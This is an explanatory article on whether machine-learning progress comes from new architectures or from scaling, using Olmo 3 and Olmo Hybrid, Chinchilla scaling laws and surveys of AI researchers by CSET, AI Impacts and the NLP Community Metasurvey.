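# Architecture or scale: what machine-learning researchers think drives progress

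## What is being compared: architecture, scale and field opinion

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data, whereas older programs followed rules that people wrote by hand. Most of its recent successes come from neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Researchers have improved these networks in two broad ways. One is to invent a better architecture, meaning the operations a network applies and the way they connect. The other is scaling, which means keeping the method broadly the same while increasing the size of the network, the amount of training data or the computing power used for training. Researchers disagree about how much of the field's progress came from each, and about which will matter more in the future. That disagreement is hard to measure because the terms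 are used loosely and people who seem to be arguing are often answering different questions.

### One model, scaled and then redesigned

Olmo 3 is a convenient example because the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research institute, released its data, code and intermediate versions along with the finished model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one version with about 7 billion parameters and another with 32 billion. Both are language models, which take some text and assign a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or a fragment of one.

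The architecture of the smaller version, Olmo 3 7B, is a transformer, the 2017 design that underlies today's leading language models. Its characteristic operation is attention, which computes how relevant each earlier token is to the current one. The model has 32 layers and passes 4,096 numbers per token from one layer to the next. In three out of four layers, attention covers only the last 4,096 tokens, which reduces computation. The parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining, the long first stage of training, used 5.93 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text. During this stage, the network repeatedly predicts the next token, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the right answers more probable.

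Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model, usually counted in arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb for training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction, and calculating how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked the rule against a detailed count for six model sizes and found the two within about 10% of each other. By this rule, training Olmo 3 7B took roughly 2.5 × 10²³ operations.

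To scale up this model, the institute doubled the layers to 64, widened them to 5,120 numbers per token and trained the resulting 32-billion-parameter network on 5.5 trillion tokens. Training took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, a little over four times as many as for the smaller model. The design also changed slightly, as the larger model uses a more efficient variant of attention.

The institute also redesigned the model. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the 7-billion-parameter size and nearly all of the training set-up, but in three of every four layers they replaced attention with a recurrent operation, which keeps a running summary of fixed size and updates it with each token. The hybrid matched the original's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, after 49% fewer training tokens, and matched its prediction error on web text after 35% fewer.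 Researchers often express such a result as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the older method would need to match the better one. The gain here depends on the measure, at about 2 on the exam and about 1.5 on web text. After pretraining, the hybrid scored 2.5 points lower than the original on code, but this deficit disappeared in the next stage of training.

### The scaling law

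A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data or compute. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gave an influential early set for language models. The version most often in use now comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, whose 2022 work also revised the earlier advice on how to divide compute between size and data:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, the model's average penalty per token. The lower the probability the model gave to the token that came next, the higher the penalty. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited training. Researchers estimate the constants E, A, B, a and b by training many models and finding the values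 that fit best; Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400.

Their published constants were slightly off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a figure and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had added to the error. They estimate E = 1.817, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366, with an especially wide margin of error on B. Putting these into the formula, with 20 training tokens per parameter throughout, gives these rounded figures.

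| Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | Compute (6ND) | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss (L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.131 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.072 | 0.066 | 1.955 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 0.032 | 0.028 | 1.878 |

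Each row uses a hundred times as much compute as the row above it. The returns diminish steeply, with the first hundredfold increase cutting the loss by 0.399, the next by 0.176 and the last by 0.077. But the gap between the loss and the floor shrinks to about 44% of its previous size each time, because multiplying N by ten divides the size term by 10^0.348, or about 2.2, however large N already is. A laboratory can therefore train small models, fit the curve and estimate the loss of one trained with much more compute.

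Merrill and colleagues tested this on their own models by fitting the formula to networks of up to about 1 billion parameters, then predicting the loss of the full-sized ones. For Olmo 3 7B, they predicted 2.16 and observed 2.17. For the 32-billion-parameter version, they predicted 2.05 and observed 2.02. These predictions are accurate enough for planning a training run but less useful for comparing designs, because the 0.03 error is as large as the difference in final loss between the transformer and the hybrid at 7 billion parameters.

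The formula also distinguishes scaling, which raises N and D, from a redesign, which changes the constants. When Merrill and colleagues kept the exponents a and b the same for both designs, the data constant B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the margins of error did not overlap. When they let all the constants vary, the margins were too wide to tell the designs apart. They tentatively conclude that the better architecture needs less data by some factor but improves with scale at much the same rate.

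Loss is also only a proxy for what people want from a model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) cites work finding that average scores across many benchmarks are fairly predictable from compute too.

### Improvements that fit neither side neatly

Many surveys ask about "algorithms", a term that covers much more than architecture. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses it for everything from a model's architecture to specific training methods. Algorithmic progress likewise includes any improvement in method that gives the same performance with less compute or data. A respondent who credits "better algorithms" may therefore not be thinking of a new architecture.

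The training recipe is the clearest example. Training programs usually make large adjustments early and small ones late, on a schedule set in advance. Hoffmann and colleagues found that setting the schedule for a run more than 25% longer than the real one clearly harms the result, even with the same network and data. Data selection is harder to classify. D in the formula is the number of tokens, regardless of their quality, but Ettinger and colleagues put much of their effort into removing duplicates, choosing the mixture of sources and repeating the better documents. Some people will count this work as data, and therefore as scale, while others will call it method.

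A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. This change of architecture helps with scaling, since the parameter count can grow much faster than the compute per token. It also complicates estimates of compute. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of training data, bases its estimates on only the parameters active for each token, which can be far fewer than the model contains. Hoffmann and colleagues noted evidence that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models fades at very large sizes, but warned that the analysis behind it had kept the amount of training data fixed and might underestimate the design's benefits.

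After pretraining, many developers apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training program rewards successful attempts. This replaces next-token loss as the training target but leaves the architecture unchanged. For Olmo 3, changes to the method and software made reinforcement learning about four times faster. More compute also improved the model when the institute later continued its best run for another 21 days on 224 chips.

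Developers can also use more compute when a model answers, by having it write out long reasoning first or by sampling many answers and picking one. This is scaling in the ordinary sense, though neither N nor D changes. Shah and colleagues collect several studies in which it brings smooth gains, including one on board-game programs where extra compute during play could substitute for compute during training.

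Architecture and scale can also depend on each other. An inductive bias is an assumption built into a model's design that favours some solutions over others. Convolutional networks, long the standard design for images, have a strong inductive bias because they search for the same small patterns everywhere in a picture. Transformers have a weaker one. Shah and colleagues recount that transformers beat convolutional networks at recognising images only once the pretraining data went far beyond the million images of ImageNet, the usual dataset at the time. It would be hard to say how much of that gain came from the design, because there was no gain with less data. However, Sastry and colleagues point out that the inventors of the transformer had about as much data and compute as earlier researchers, so inventing it did not require greater scale.

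### "The Bitter Lesson"

Later surveys often refer to *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) argues that general methods that can exploit ever cheaper computing, above all search and learning, eventually far outperform methods that build in human knowledge of a subject. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each, he writes, building in knowledge helped at first and pleased the researchers, but later held back progress. He objects to hand-built knowledge, not to architecture research as a whole, and a new architecture that assumes little and makes better use of compute would fit his thesis.

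### Five questions that people confuse

"Is it architecture or scale?" can stand for any of these:

- What drove past progress? This is a question about causes, and measurement can answer part of it.
- What will drive future progress? This is a forecast. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, surveyed more than four hundred AI researchers, and AIhub's *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), an interview about the results, describes how they compared compute's role in the next decade with its role in the last.
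- Will scaling alone suffice for some goal? The goal might be AGI (artificial general intelligence), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though surveys define it differently or not at all. Scaling maximalism is the view that existing techniques, given enough compute and data, will suffice for practically any important problem. A researcher can think scale the largest driver by far and still reject this, since one missing ingredient is enough to make it false.
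- Where should the field put more effort? The answer depends on what others are already doing. Someone who expects most gains to come from scale may still want more people working on architecture, on the grounds that companies will pay for the scaling anyway.
- What limits a researcher's own work? A laboratory short of skilled people may have all the chips it can use, and its answer says little about what moves the field as a whole.

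One person can consistently answer "scale" to the question about the past and "architecture" to the one about the future. Suppose she credits most of the past gains to compute. By an estimate Shah and colleagues cite, the compute in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024, or more than a hundred-million-fold in total. At the bottom of the table, however, another hundredfold increase brings a fifth of the improvement that the first one did. A redesign with a compute-equivalent gain of 2 saves 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations for a model in the top row and 1.2 × 10²⁶ for one in the bottom row, a million times as much. She can therefore expect more from architecture now without changing her view of the past. Someone else could just as consistently believe that the transformer was the breakthrough and that further progress will come from giving it more compute.

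### Three meanings of consensus

Statements about what "the field" thinks are similarly ambiguous. Consensus can mean what researchers believe, which a survey can measure if its respondents represent the field, or what they think other researchers believe (perceived consensus). *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) asked specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language, about both. Respondents greatly overestimated their colleagues' support for scaling maximalism. Such a mistake can still matter, because researchers may choose projects they expect reviewers and employers to favour.

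Consensus can also mean what researchers act on: the papers they write, the systems they build and the hardware they buy. Shah and colleagues take the growth in training compute as a sign that developers believe in scale. That is a fair inference for companies spending their own money, though a company might also buy chips because its rivals do, or because a predictable return is easier to budget for than a new idea. The inference is much weaker for a doctoral student with a single graphics card, who may be convinced that scale matters most but write about architecture because that is the research she can do with one card.

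## Surveys asking what drives progress

Two organisations have asked AI researchers directly what drives progress: CSET in 2022, and AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, in 2022 and 2023. In all three surveys, computing came out ahead of every other factor as a cause of past progress. The answers about algorithms vary much more, and neither organisation asked about architecture by name.

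### Compute for the past decade, algorithms for the next

CSET ran most of its survey in June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT launched. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024), in *Resource Democratization*, drew the sample from two lists. The first contained 27,172 authors with a US affiliation who had published in any of 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021. Industry researchers publish less in those places, so the team used LinkedIn to build a second list of 3,894 people who worked as AI engineers or held technical jobs at one of 46 AI start-ups.

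The survey received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones from these roughly 31,000 names. Of the people who finished, 274 (67%) worked in academia, 120 (29%) in industry and 14 (3%) in government. Most industry respondents (84 of 120) worked at companies with more than 500 employees. The results therefore mainly reflect the views of American university researchers.

CSET asked how far respondents agreed that AI progress over the past decade had resulted from each of five factors, and then how far they agreed that progress over the next decade would. These are the shares who strongly agreed:

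| Factor | Past decade | Next decade | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% | −19 |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% | −3 |
| Stronger backing for AI work | 33% | 42% | +9 |
| A larger number of researchers | 32% | 35% | +3 |
| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% | +22 |

Compute drops from first place to fourth, and algorithms rise from last to first. Only these two changes are statistically significant.

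Respondents rated each of the five factors separately and could strongly agree with all of them or none, so the figures are not a ranking, though they are easy to misread as one. *The AI innovation race*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, misread them this way when it stated that 59% of respondents thought computing power had been the primary driver. The past-decade column adds up to 202%, so the average respondent strongly agreed with about two factors. At least 6% must have strongly agreed about both compute and data, because 59% and 47% add up to 106%. The 59% may well include people who think data mattered most and compute nearly as much, and it leaves out anyone who thinks compute mattered most but ticked only "agree". CSET has kept the individual responses private because of research-ethics restrictions, so outsiders cannot count how many people rated compute above everything else.

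CSET's tables don't show why so many more people expected algorithms to matter in future. General caution about forecasting would not explain it, since total strong agreement is slightly higher for the next decade (214%) than for the past one. Respondents may have expected compute to become too expensive. Gelles and colleagues cite earlier work which concluded that if compute kept growing at the pace of the time, the economic and environmental costs would be unrealistic.

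In its 2023 report on the survey, CSET warns that the forecast may reflect researchers' own interests, because they tend to find progress through sheer compute less interesting than progress that needs their creativity. Gilbert + Tobin quote this passage, which echoes Sutton's essay on the "bitter lesson". There is some evidence against this explanation in CSET's table. The same bias should have raised the figure for algorithms in past progress too, but that figure was the lowest of the five. Perhaps wishful thinking affects forecasts more because the past is harder to dispute.

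### What researchers need for their own work

CSET also asked respondents which of their own projects from the previous five years had contributed most to their field. 90% rated "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" as very or extremely important to that project's success, while 52% said the same of large amounts of compute and 51% of unique data.

These were again separate ratings, but CSET also asked respondents to choose their first spending priority if the budget of their current or most recent project doubled. About half (52%) would hire researchers, programmers or engineers. About a fifth would buy more or better compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data.

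Algorithms do not appear among the answers to either question, so the enthusiasm for talent is hard to interpret. Respondents who favoured talent may have been thinking partly of people who might invent better algorithms, or equally of the engineers who keep large training runs going.

CSET also asked how often, over the past two years, shortages had made people reject, revise or abandon a project. A lack of data had led to all three more often than a lack of compute. A lack of available researchers had led people to reject or abandon projects more often than a lack of compute, but to revise them about as often. Still, 76% had revised a project at least "sometimes" because of a compute shortage, while 43% had never rejected one for that reason. Many researchers who run short of compute seem to shrink the experiment and continue.

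Such figures leave out projects that nobody seriously considered. Gelles and Kinoshita told AIhub that academics without much compute have already settled into subfields and projects that need little of it. One respondent chose such work on purpose and saw "several lifetimes worth of projects" there. Another complained that reviewers often reject papers for having too few experiments when the researchers lacked the compute to run more. Both may be right, since a shortage of compute can redirect a field without stopping many individual projects.

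Researchers who had used more compute were more likely to agree that compute had driven past progress and would drive future progress. CSET measured use by the number of GPU-hours each respondent had used on their most compute-intensive project, where one GPU-hour is one graphics chip, the usual hardware for training, running for an hour. Heavier users also worried more that a lack of compute would limit their future contributions, had more often changed plans because they lacked it, and more often chose extra compute as their top budget priority. Academics who had used the most compute were the most worried.

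It is unclear whether researchers who believe in scale choose compute-heavy work or whether the work convinces them. Either way, the percentages for the whole sample depend on how many heavy users of compute it includes. Gelles and colleagues accept that compute currently limits progress towards more general models, but conclude that this affects only a small minority of researchers. Compute can therefore limit progress at the frontier even if most people in the field mainly want better colleagues.

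Respondents in universities and companies differed less than one might expect. Academics reported spending less money on compute but using a similar number of GPU-hours, though this comparison is rough because an hour on an old chip counts the same as an hour on a new one. Academics were also more likely to report that their compute needs had grown faster than their access.

### Imagining half as much of each input

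AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asked respondents to estimate how much less AI capabilities would have progressed in the past if one input had been scarcer. The survey went to authors from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them replied at least in part. Each received a random selection of questions, so fewer people answered any single question.

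| Input | Change that respondents imagined | Median loss of progress, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher effort | Half as many researchers, of the same quality | 25% |
| Cheaper hardware | Computing costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 60% |
| Training data | Half as much effort on the size and availability of datasets | 50% |
| Funding | Half as much, in both academic and industry laboratories | 35% |
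| Algorithms | Half as much progress in AI algorithms | 50% |

The five medians in the last column add up to 220%, so they cannot be read as shares of credit, in which 60% of progress is due to hardware and 50% to algorithms. If progress were the sum of five separate contributions, and halving an input removed half of its contribution, the five losses would add up to only 50%, less than a quarter of the medians' total.

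The total is probably this high mainly because the inputs depend on each other, though medians from different groups of people also need not add up neatly. A larger dataset is of little use without the compute to train on it, and researchers need both to find out whether a new algorithm works. In the extreme case where progress is proportional to all five inputs multiplied together, halving any one of them would halve progress, so every answer would be 50% and the total would be 250%. The actual answers are much closer to this case than to one in which each input contributes a separate share of progress.

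The inputs also overlap. Funding pays for researchers, chips and datasets, so anyone who imagines half the funding is already imagining less of those too. Similarly, researchers invent the algorithms, so imagining fewer researchers means imagining less progress on algorithms.

Hardware's first place needs particular care, because AI Impacts asked about a cut larger than a halving. If hardware costs had fallen 5-fold instead of 20-fold, hardware would be four times as expensive, and a fixed budget would buy a quarter of the compute. This can be compared with a halving if we assume that each halving of affordable compute leaves the same fraction of progress. Two halvings leave 40%, so one would leave the square root of 0.40, or about 63%, a loss of about 37%. On that assumption, hardware falls behind data and algorithms and is about level with funding.

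AI Impacts chose a 5-fold fall for a reason, though. Hardware costs fall by multiplication, and on a logarithmic scale a 5-fold fall is about half of a 20-fold one (an exact half would be about 4.5-fold). So the question roughly halves *progress* in hardware, just as the algorithms question halves progress in algorithms. AI Impacts suggested that respondents might picture slower algorithmic progress as "conceptual insights being half as frequent". For anyone who thinks insights compound as hardware improvements do, 60% and 50% are directly comparable and hardware keeps its lead. The published results do not show how many respondents thought of it this way.

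Cheaper hardware is also only part of scaling. Training compute in the largest runs has grown an estimated fourfold a year, which would be roughly a million-fold over ten years. A 20-fold fall in the cost of computing accounts for a small part of that, and much of the rest came from developers spending more. None of the five questions is about what would have happened if AI developers had trained much smaller models.

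### The 2023 repeat

AI Impacts asked a larger group the same questions in October 2023, drawing on six publication venues instead of two. The survey received 2,778 responses, though again only some respondents saw these questions. Falling hardware costs still ranked first. But Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote in the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have had the least effect. Algorithms thus fell from joint second to near the bottom in little more than a year.

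The size of this fall is harder to establish, because the preprint shows the 2023 medians only as lines in a chart, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) provides the anonymised responses but no medians for these questions. The preprint describes the answers as relatively even, so the gaps between the inputs may be modest. It treats this evenness as evidence against the common story that cheap computing is the dominant driver. The 2025 journal version, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, kept the finding about hardware but left out the remark about algorithms and the argument about cheap computing.

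A change in who took part probably doesn't explain the difference, because respondents from the four added venues answered much like the others on the questions that the team compared. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the surveys and may have persuaded some people that scale mattered more than new ideas. But answers varied widely in 2023, and the 2022 medians are round numbers, as one would expect from people who are guessing, so a fairly small shift in opinion can move an input several places in the ranking.

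Some respondents may also have misunderstood the questions. In both versions of the paper, the researchers report many more answers of 0% and 100% than they would expect. An answer of 100% to the question about researcher effort means that half as many researchers would have made no progress at all, which few people can believe. Some respondents may have given the amount of progress that would *remain*, so that 100% meant no loss and 0% meant total loss. According to the journal version, the team excluded no answers to these questions. Extreme answers affect a median less than an average, but they can still shift it if there are many of them.

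The low figure for researcher effort is compatible with CSET's 90% for talent. A project may fail without the one person who understands it, while a field that lost half its researchers may still make most of the same discoveries, only later. CSET's respondents also rated headcount modestly for the field as a whole, with 32% strongly agreeing that more researchers had driven past progress.

### Two earlier surveys

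Researchers had answered related questions before, but in forms that are harder to use. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled four groups in 2012 and 2013: people at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, people at two AGI conferences, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the hundred most-cited authors in the field. Of the 170 responses, 72 came from the AGI conferences. Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to machines that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and let respondents choose several answers from a list of 17.

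Respondents chose cognitive science most often (47.9%), followed by "integrated cognitive architectures" and algorithms from computational neuroscience (42.0% each), artificial neural networks (39.6%), faster hardware (37.3%) and large datasets (35.5%). Another 32.5% chose methods that are still completely unknown, and 21.3% chose logic-based systems, once the mainstream of AI.

These answers are weak evidence of an early majority for ideas over scale. Neural networks and faster hardware were only about four votes apart. Respondents ticked nearly five answers each on average, so many must have chosen both a method and a resource. Müller and Bostrom included the question partly to get people thinking before they gave dates, and wrote that the particular options were "not of much significance". The word "architectures" can also mislead here. A cognitive architecture is a plan for combining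 faculties such as memory, perception and reasoning in one system, which has little to do with the choice between attention and some other operation inside a neural network.

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked only about compute. They surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and received 164 complete responses. They showed respondents a chart in which the compute behind notable AI systems doubled every 3.5 months, then asked how much faster AI progress would be if all researchers had unlimited computing resources.

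A bare majority, 51.2%, expected unlimited compute to speed up progress by 100% or more. Gelles and colleagues later summarised the result more loosely, as a majority expecting a gain of 50% or more. Nearly half did not expect even a doubling, which suggests that they thought something else would soon hold progress back, so the result does not show that respondents saw compute as the main constraint. The other constraint may have been data or talent, but as Gelles and colleagues point out, the survey had no comparable question about those.

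### Better algorithms and new architectures

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated CSET's list of factors or AI Impacts' list of inputs, so the latest answers to these questions date from October 2023. The CSET and AI Impacts surveys agree reasonably well about the role of scale in past progress. More compute had the highest share of strong agreement in the CSET survey, and cheaper hardware had the largest estimated effect in both AI Impacts surveys, subject to the problem with the size of the cut. Data came second in the CSET survey and joint second in the 2022 AI Impacts survey. The data results only partly support the case for scale, because both organisations combined the amount of data with its quality or availability.

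The surveys' results differ on algorithms. Better algorithms ranked last of five factors for the past decade in the CSET survey, joint second in AI Impacts' 2022 survey and near the bottom in its 2023 survey. Wording may explain some of the difference. AI Impacts mentioned "conceptual insights", which might bring the transformer to mind, while CSET's "better algorithms" is vaguer. But AI Impacts used the same question in both years, so wording cannot explain why its results changed.

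Architecture is one part of algorithmic progress, so survey answers about algorithms set an upper limit on what respondents would have said about architecture. Anyone who strongly agrees that new architectures drove progress should also strongly agree that better algorithms did. If CSET's respondents were consistent, at most 31% would have strongly agreed about architecture for the past decade, compared with 59% for compute. Similarly, halving progress in architecture cannot reduce AI progress more than halving progress in all algorithms would, so architecture's median in the 2022 AI Impacts survey could not have been above 50%. The CSET result for the past therefore also holds for architecture alone, and the gap with compute is, if anything, larger.

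In the forecast for the next decade, however, 53% strongly agreed about better algorithms and 40% about more compute. The 53% is again only an upper limit for architecture, so the true figure for architecture could be above the 40% for compute or far below it.

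## Surveys asking whether scaling is enough

In two surveys, most respondents doubted that scaling would be enough. In 2022, only 17% of language researchers agreed that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve any important problem in their field. In a survey published in March 2025, 76% of respondents from the wider AI community thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Neither result shows support for new architectures, because respondents who doubt scaling may think AI lacks something else, and the 2022 respondents were also divided about architecture research.

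### The NLP Community Metasurvey

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* reports the results of the NLP Community Metasurvey, which eleven researchers ran in May and June 2022. They took the idea from David Bourget and David Chalmers, who had asked fellow philosophers for their own views on disputed questions and for their guesses about what everyone else thought.

The team received 480 complete responses but reports results only for the 327 respondents who had co-authored at least two papers in the previous three years at venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main professional society for language research. The team counted 6,323 people who met that condition, so the results cover about 5% of the field's active authors. Of the respondents included, 73% worked in academia and 22% in industry.

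Respondents read statements and chose "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" or "disagree". There was no neutral option, and the instructions told people to pick a side if they leaned even slightly one way. The team counts "agree" and "weakly agree" together and leaves out people who took no side, for instance because they felt they knew too little. On most questions, under 10% of respondents took no side.

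The survey's strong statement about scaling held that "scaled-up implementations of established existing techniques" would, with the compute and data "that could come to exist this century", be "sufficient to practically solve any important real-world problem or application in NLP". Only 17% of respondents agreed or weakly agreed. On average, respondents had predicted that 47% would, which was the largest gap between predicted and actual agreement in the survey.

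The word "any" makes the statement easy to reject, so the 17% doesn't measure how many researchers think scale matters most. But the statement also allows for whatever compute and data might exist by 2100, which makes it easier to accept. The 83% who disagreed is therefore a high figure, because disagreeing implied that the methods of 2022 would fail to solve at least one important language problem for the rest of the century, however much hardware people used.

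"Established existing techniques" is harder to define. Developers now apply reinforcement learning after pretraining, using ideas that were familiar in 2022 but at a new scale and for new purposes. Respondents could therefore disagree about whether today's models are the old techniques scaled up or include the new ingredient that some of them had said would be necessary.

The table shows how the scaling statement compares with others on related subjects.

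| Statement, abridged | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough for any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scaling up models | 72% | 58% |
| Strong inductive biases designed by experts will be necessary for some important problems | 51% | 32–39% |
| Explicit representations of linguistic structure will be necessary for some important problems | 50% | 31–38% |
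| Linguistics or cognitive science will clearly inspire at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 | 61% | 42–49% |
| NLP researchers should draw more on neighbouring fields | 82% | 53% |

Three of the predictions are ranges because the team reports only that respondents underestimated agreement with those statements by 12 to 19 percentage points.

The 72% who saw too much focus on scale were answering a question about priorities. In the same survey, 57% agreed that recent large-scale modelling was a significant step towards AGI, so many respondents must have thought that scaling was producing progress but getting too much attention.

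Part of the objection seems to have been about who does the scaling. In the survey, 74% agreed that private firms have too much influence over the field, and this statement was more closely linked to the complaint about scale than any other from outside that complaint's section. Academics were much more likely than industry researchers to agree with it (82% against 58%). For some respondents, "too much focus on scale" may have meant that a few rich companies were setting the agenda.

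### What respondents wanted instead

The statement about inductive biases comes closest to the question of whether designers need to build more into their models. Its examples of strong biases were universal grammar (the theory that people are born with knowledge of the basic structure of language), symbolic systems, and basic operations inspired by human cognition. Respondents split almost evenly, with 51% agreeing that such biases would be necessary.

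That result surprised the team because the trend for years had been towards networks with few built-in assumptions, trained from start to finish on data, and half the respondents seemed to expect it to reverse. The team was even more surprised that 61% expected linguistics or cognitive science to inspire a leading system by 2030. The team thought the most-cited systems of 2022 took little from cognitive science beyond loose notions of neurons, attention and tokens.

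The near-even split over expert-designed biases is also different from a split over whether scaling is enough. If 83% thought existing techniques would fall short and 49% saw no need for expert-designed biases, then at least about a third of respondents must have held both views, leaving aside those who took no side. Presumably they thought progress would need a new general method. That could be an architecture with few built-in assumptions, in the spirit of "The Bitter Lesson", but it could equally be a better way of training or a different kind of data. None of the agree-or-disagree statements covered this position.

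The team did ask directly about architecture research, but with a negative statement, that "the majority of research on model architectures" from the previous five years was "on the wrong track". They put the same statement about research on open-ended text generation, on models designed to be explainable, and on interpreting opaque models. Among respondents who took a side, agreement ranged from 37% to 50% across the four subjects, so the figure for architecture research lies somewhere in that range.

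Respondents who doubted scale did not necessarily trust the people who design architectures. Criticism of architecture research went most noticeably with a low opinion of the whole field. Its correlation with the statement that most NLP research is of "dubious scientific value" was 0.40, one of the three strongest between different sections of the survey. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of answers rank people in the same order, and 0 means that they are unrelated.) The critics were not mainly enthusiasts for scale, since the pairing of "architecture research is on the wrong track" with "scaling will be enough" is not among the twenty strongest correlations between sections, which go down to 0.28.

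The team admits that "on the wrong track" is vague. One respondent asked whether it meant asking the wrong question or finding the wrong solutions. The statement was also about the *majority* of research, so the result doesn't show that respondents think architecture is unimportant. If researchers published a hundred transformer variants that came to nothing and one that changed the field, most of their work would have been on the wrong track, but architecture research would still have been worth doing.

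The survey also asked respondents to choose where the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from, whereas CSET had its respondents rate five factors separately. The options were hardware and data scaling, algorithmic improvements in machine learning, data procurement and labelling practices, problem formulation and task design, or something else. Problem formulation and task design came first with 33%. Only 12% had predicted this. On average, respondents expected it to come third and hardware and data scaling to come first.

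Problem formulation means deciding what a system should be asked to do and what counts as doing it well. An example would be treating translation, summarising and question answering as a single task of producing text. Problem formulation involves neither a new architecture nor more scale, and most surveys about the sources of progress don't offer it as an answer. Architecture would fall under algorithmic improvements, which ranked below the top answer, so fewer than a third of respondents can have had architecture in mind.

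The team raises the possibility that the 82% who wanted more insight from neighbouring fields were engaging in some wishful thinking. It asks why, if so many people want such work, there isn't more of it, and suggests that few researchers know how to get results that way. The same could be true of any alternative to scaling, because it is easier to agree that something else is needed than to name a method that works.

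### Loose clusters of opinion

People who believe in scaling form a camp to some extent. The statement that best predicted other views was that a model trained only on text could understand language in some meaningful sense, given enough data and compute. People who agreed with it were more likely to think that recent large-scale work was a step towards AGI (a correlation of 0.42) and that scaling existing techniques would be enough (0.30). They were less likely to think that linguistic structure was necessary (−0.38) or that the field focused too much on scale (−0.35). The team calls the two tendencies "LM optimist" and "LM pessimist", where LM stands for language model.

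These modest correlations would be clear enough in a chart of all 327 people but would help little in guessing any one person's view.

A second analysis gave much the same result. The team applied principal component analysis to 101 numbers for each respondent, covering opinions and personal details such as job and location. The first component, which is the weighted combination of these numbers on which respondents differed most, accounted for 11.7% of the total variation. The team labelled it "scaling maximalism". People at one end of it tended to think that language models can understand language, that the carbon footprint of training isn't a major concern, that the field's focus on scale isn't excessive and that linguistic structure isn't necessary.

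The statement that scaling will be enough is not among the five that the team lists as most closely tied to this component. This is probably because so few people agreed with it that their answers did little to tell them apart. The label therefore describes a general enthusiasm for large models more than the strict claim that nothing else is needed.

Attitudes to large models were the main thing these researchers differed on, accounting for 11.7% of the variation. The second largest of the 101 components accounted for 5.5%, and the average one for about 1%. But almost nine-tenths of the variation was unrelated to those attitudes, and it took 34 components to account for 80%. The team warns that individuals "cannot be cleanly split into these camps", and that reducing opinion to pro-scale and anti-scale would hide much disagreement within each side.

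### Why support for scaling looked larger than it was

Guessing may explain part of the 30-point gap between the average prediction for the scaling statement, 47%, and the true figure, 17%. Respondents chose one of five ranges, from 0–20% to 80–100%, and the team treated each choice as the middle of its range. People who have no idea what their colleagues think tend to choose a range near the centre, which would produce an average close to 47%. Predictions for the statement also varied a lot, which is consistent with guessing. Because the true figure was so low, nearly all wrong guesses would have been too high.

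Guessing can't fully explain the errors, though. It pulls predictions towards 50%, but respondents predicted figures in the thirties for linguistic structure and expert-designed biases, where the true figures were 50% and 51%. In both cases they overestimated the field's enthusiasm for scale. On almost every other question in the survey, opinion was less evenly divided than respondents expected.

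The team suspects that public discussion misled people. Google had published PaLM, a very large language model, only weeks before the survey opened, and such results attract more attention than sceptics' doubts. Social media probably made the effect stronger. Of the respondents, 18% posted routinely on Twitter and another 58% followed it without posting much, so a small group wrote much of what the majority read there. Citations may mislead in the same way. In the survey, 82% of respondents expected industry to produce the most-cited papers of the next decade, and anyone who judges opinion by citations will mostly see the views of companies that can afford to scale.

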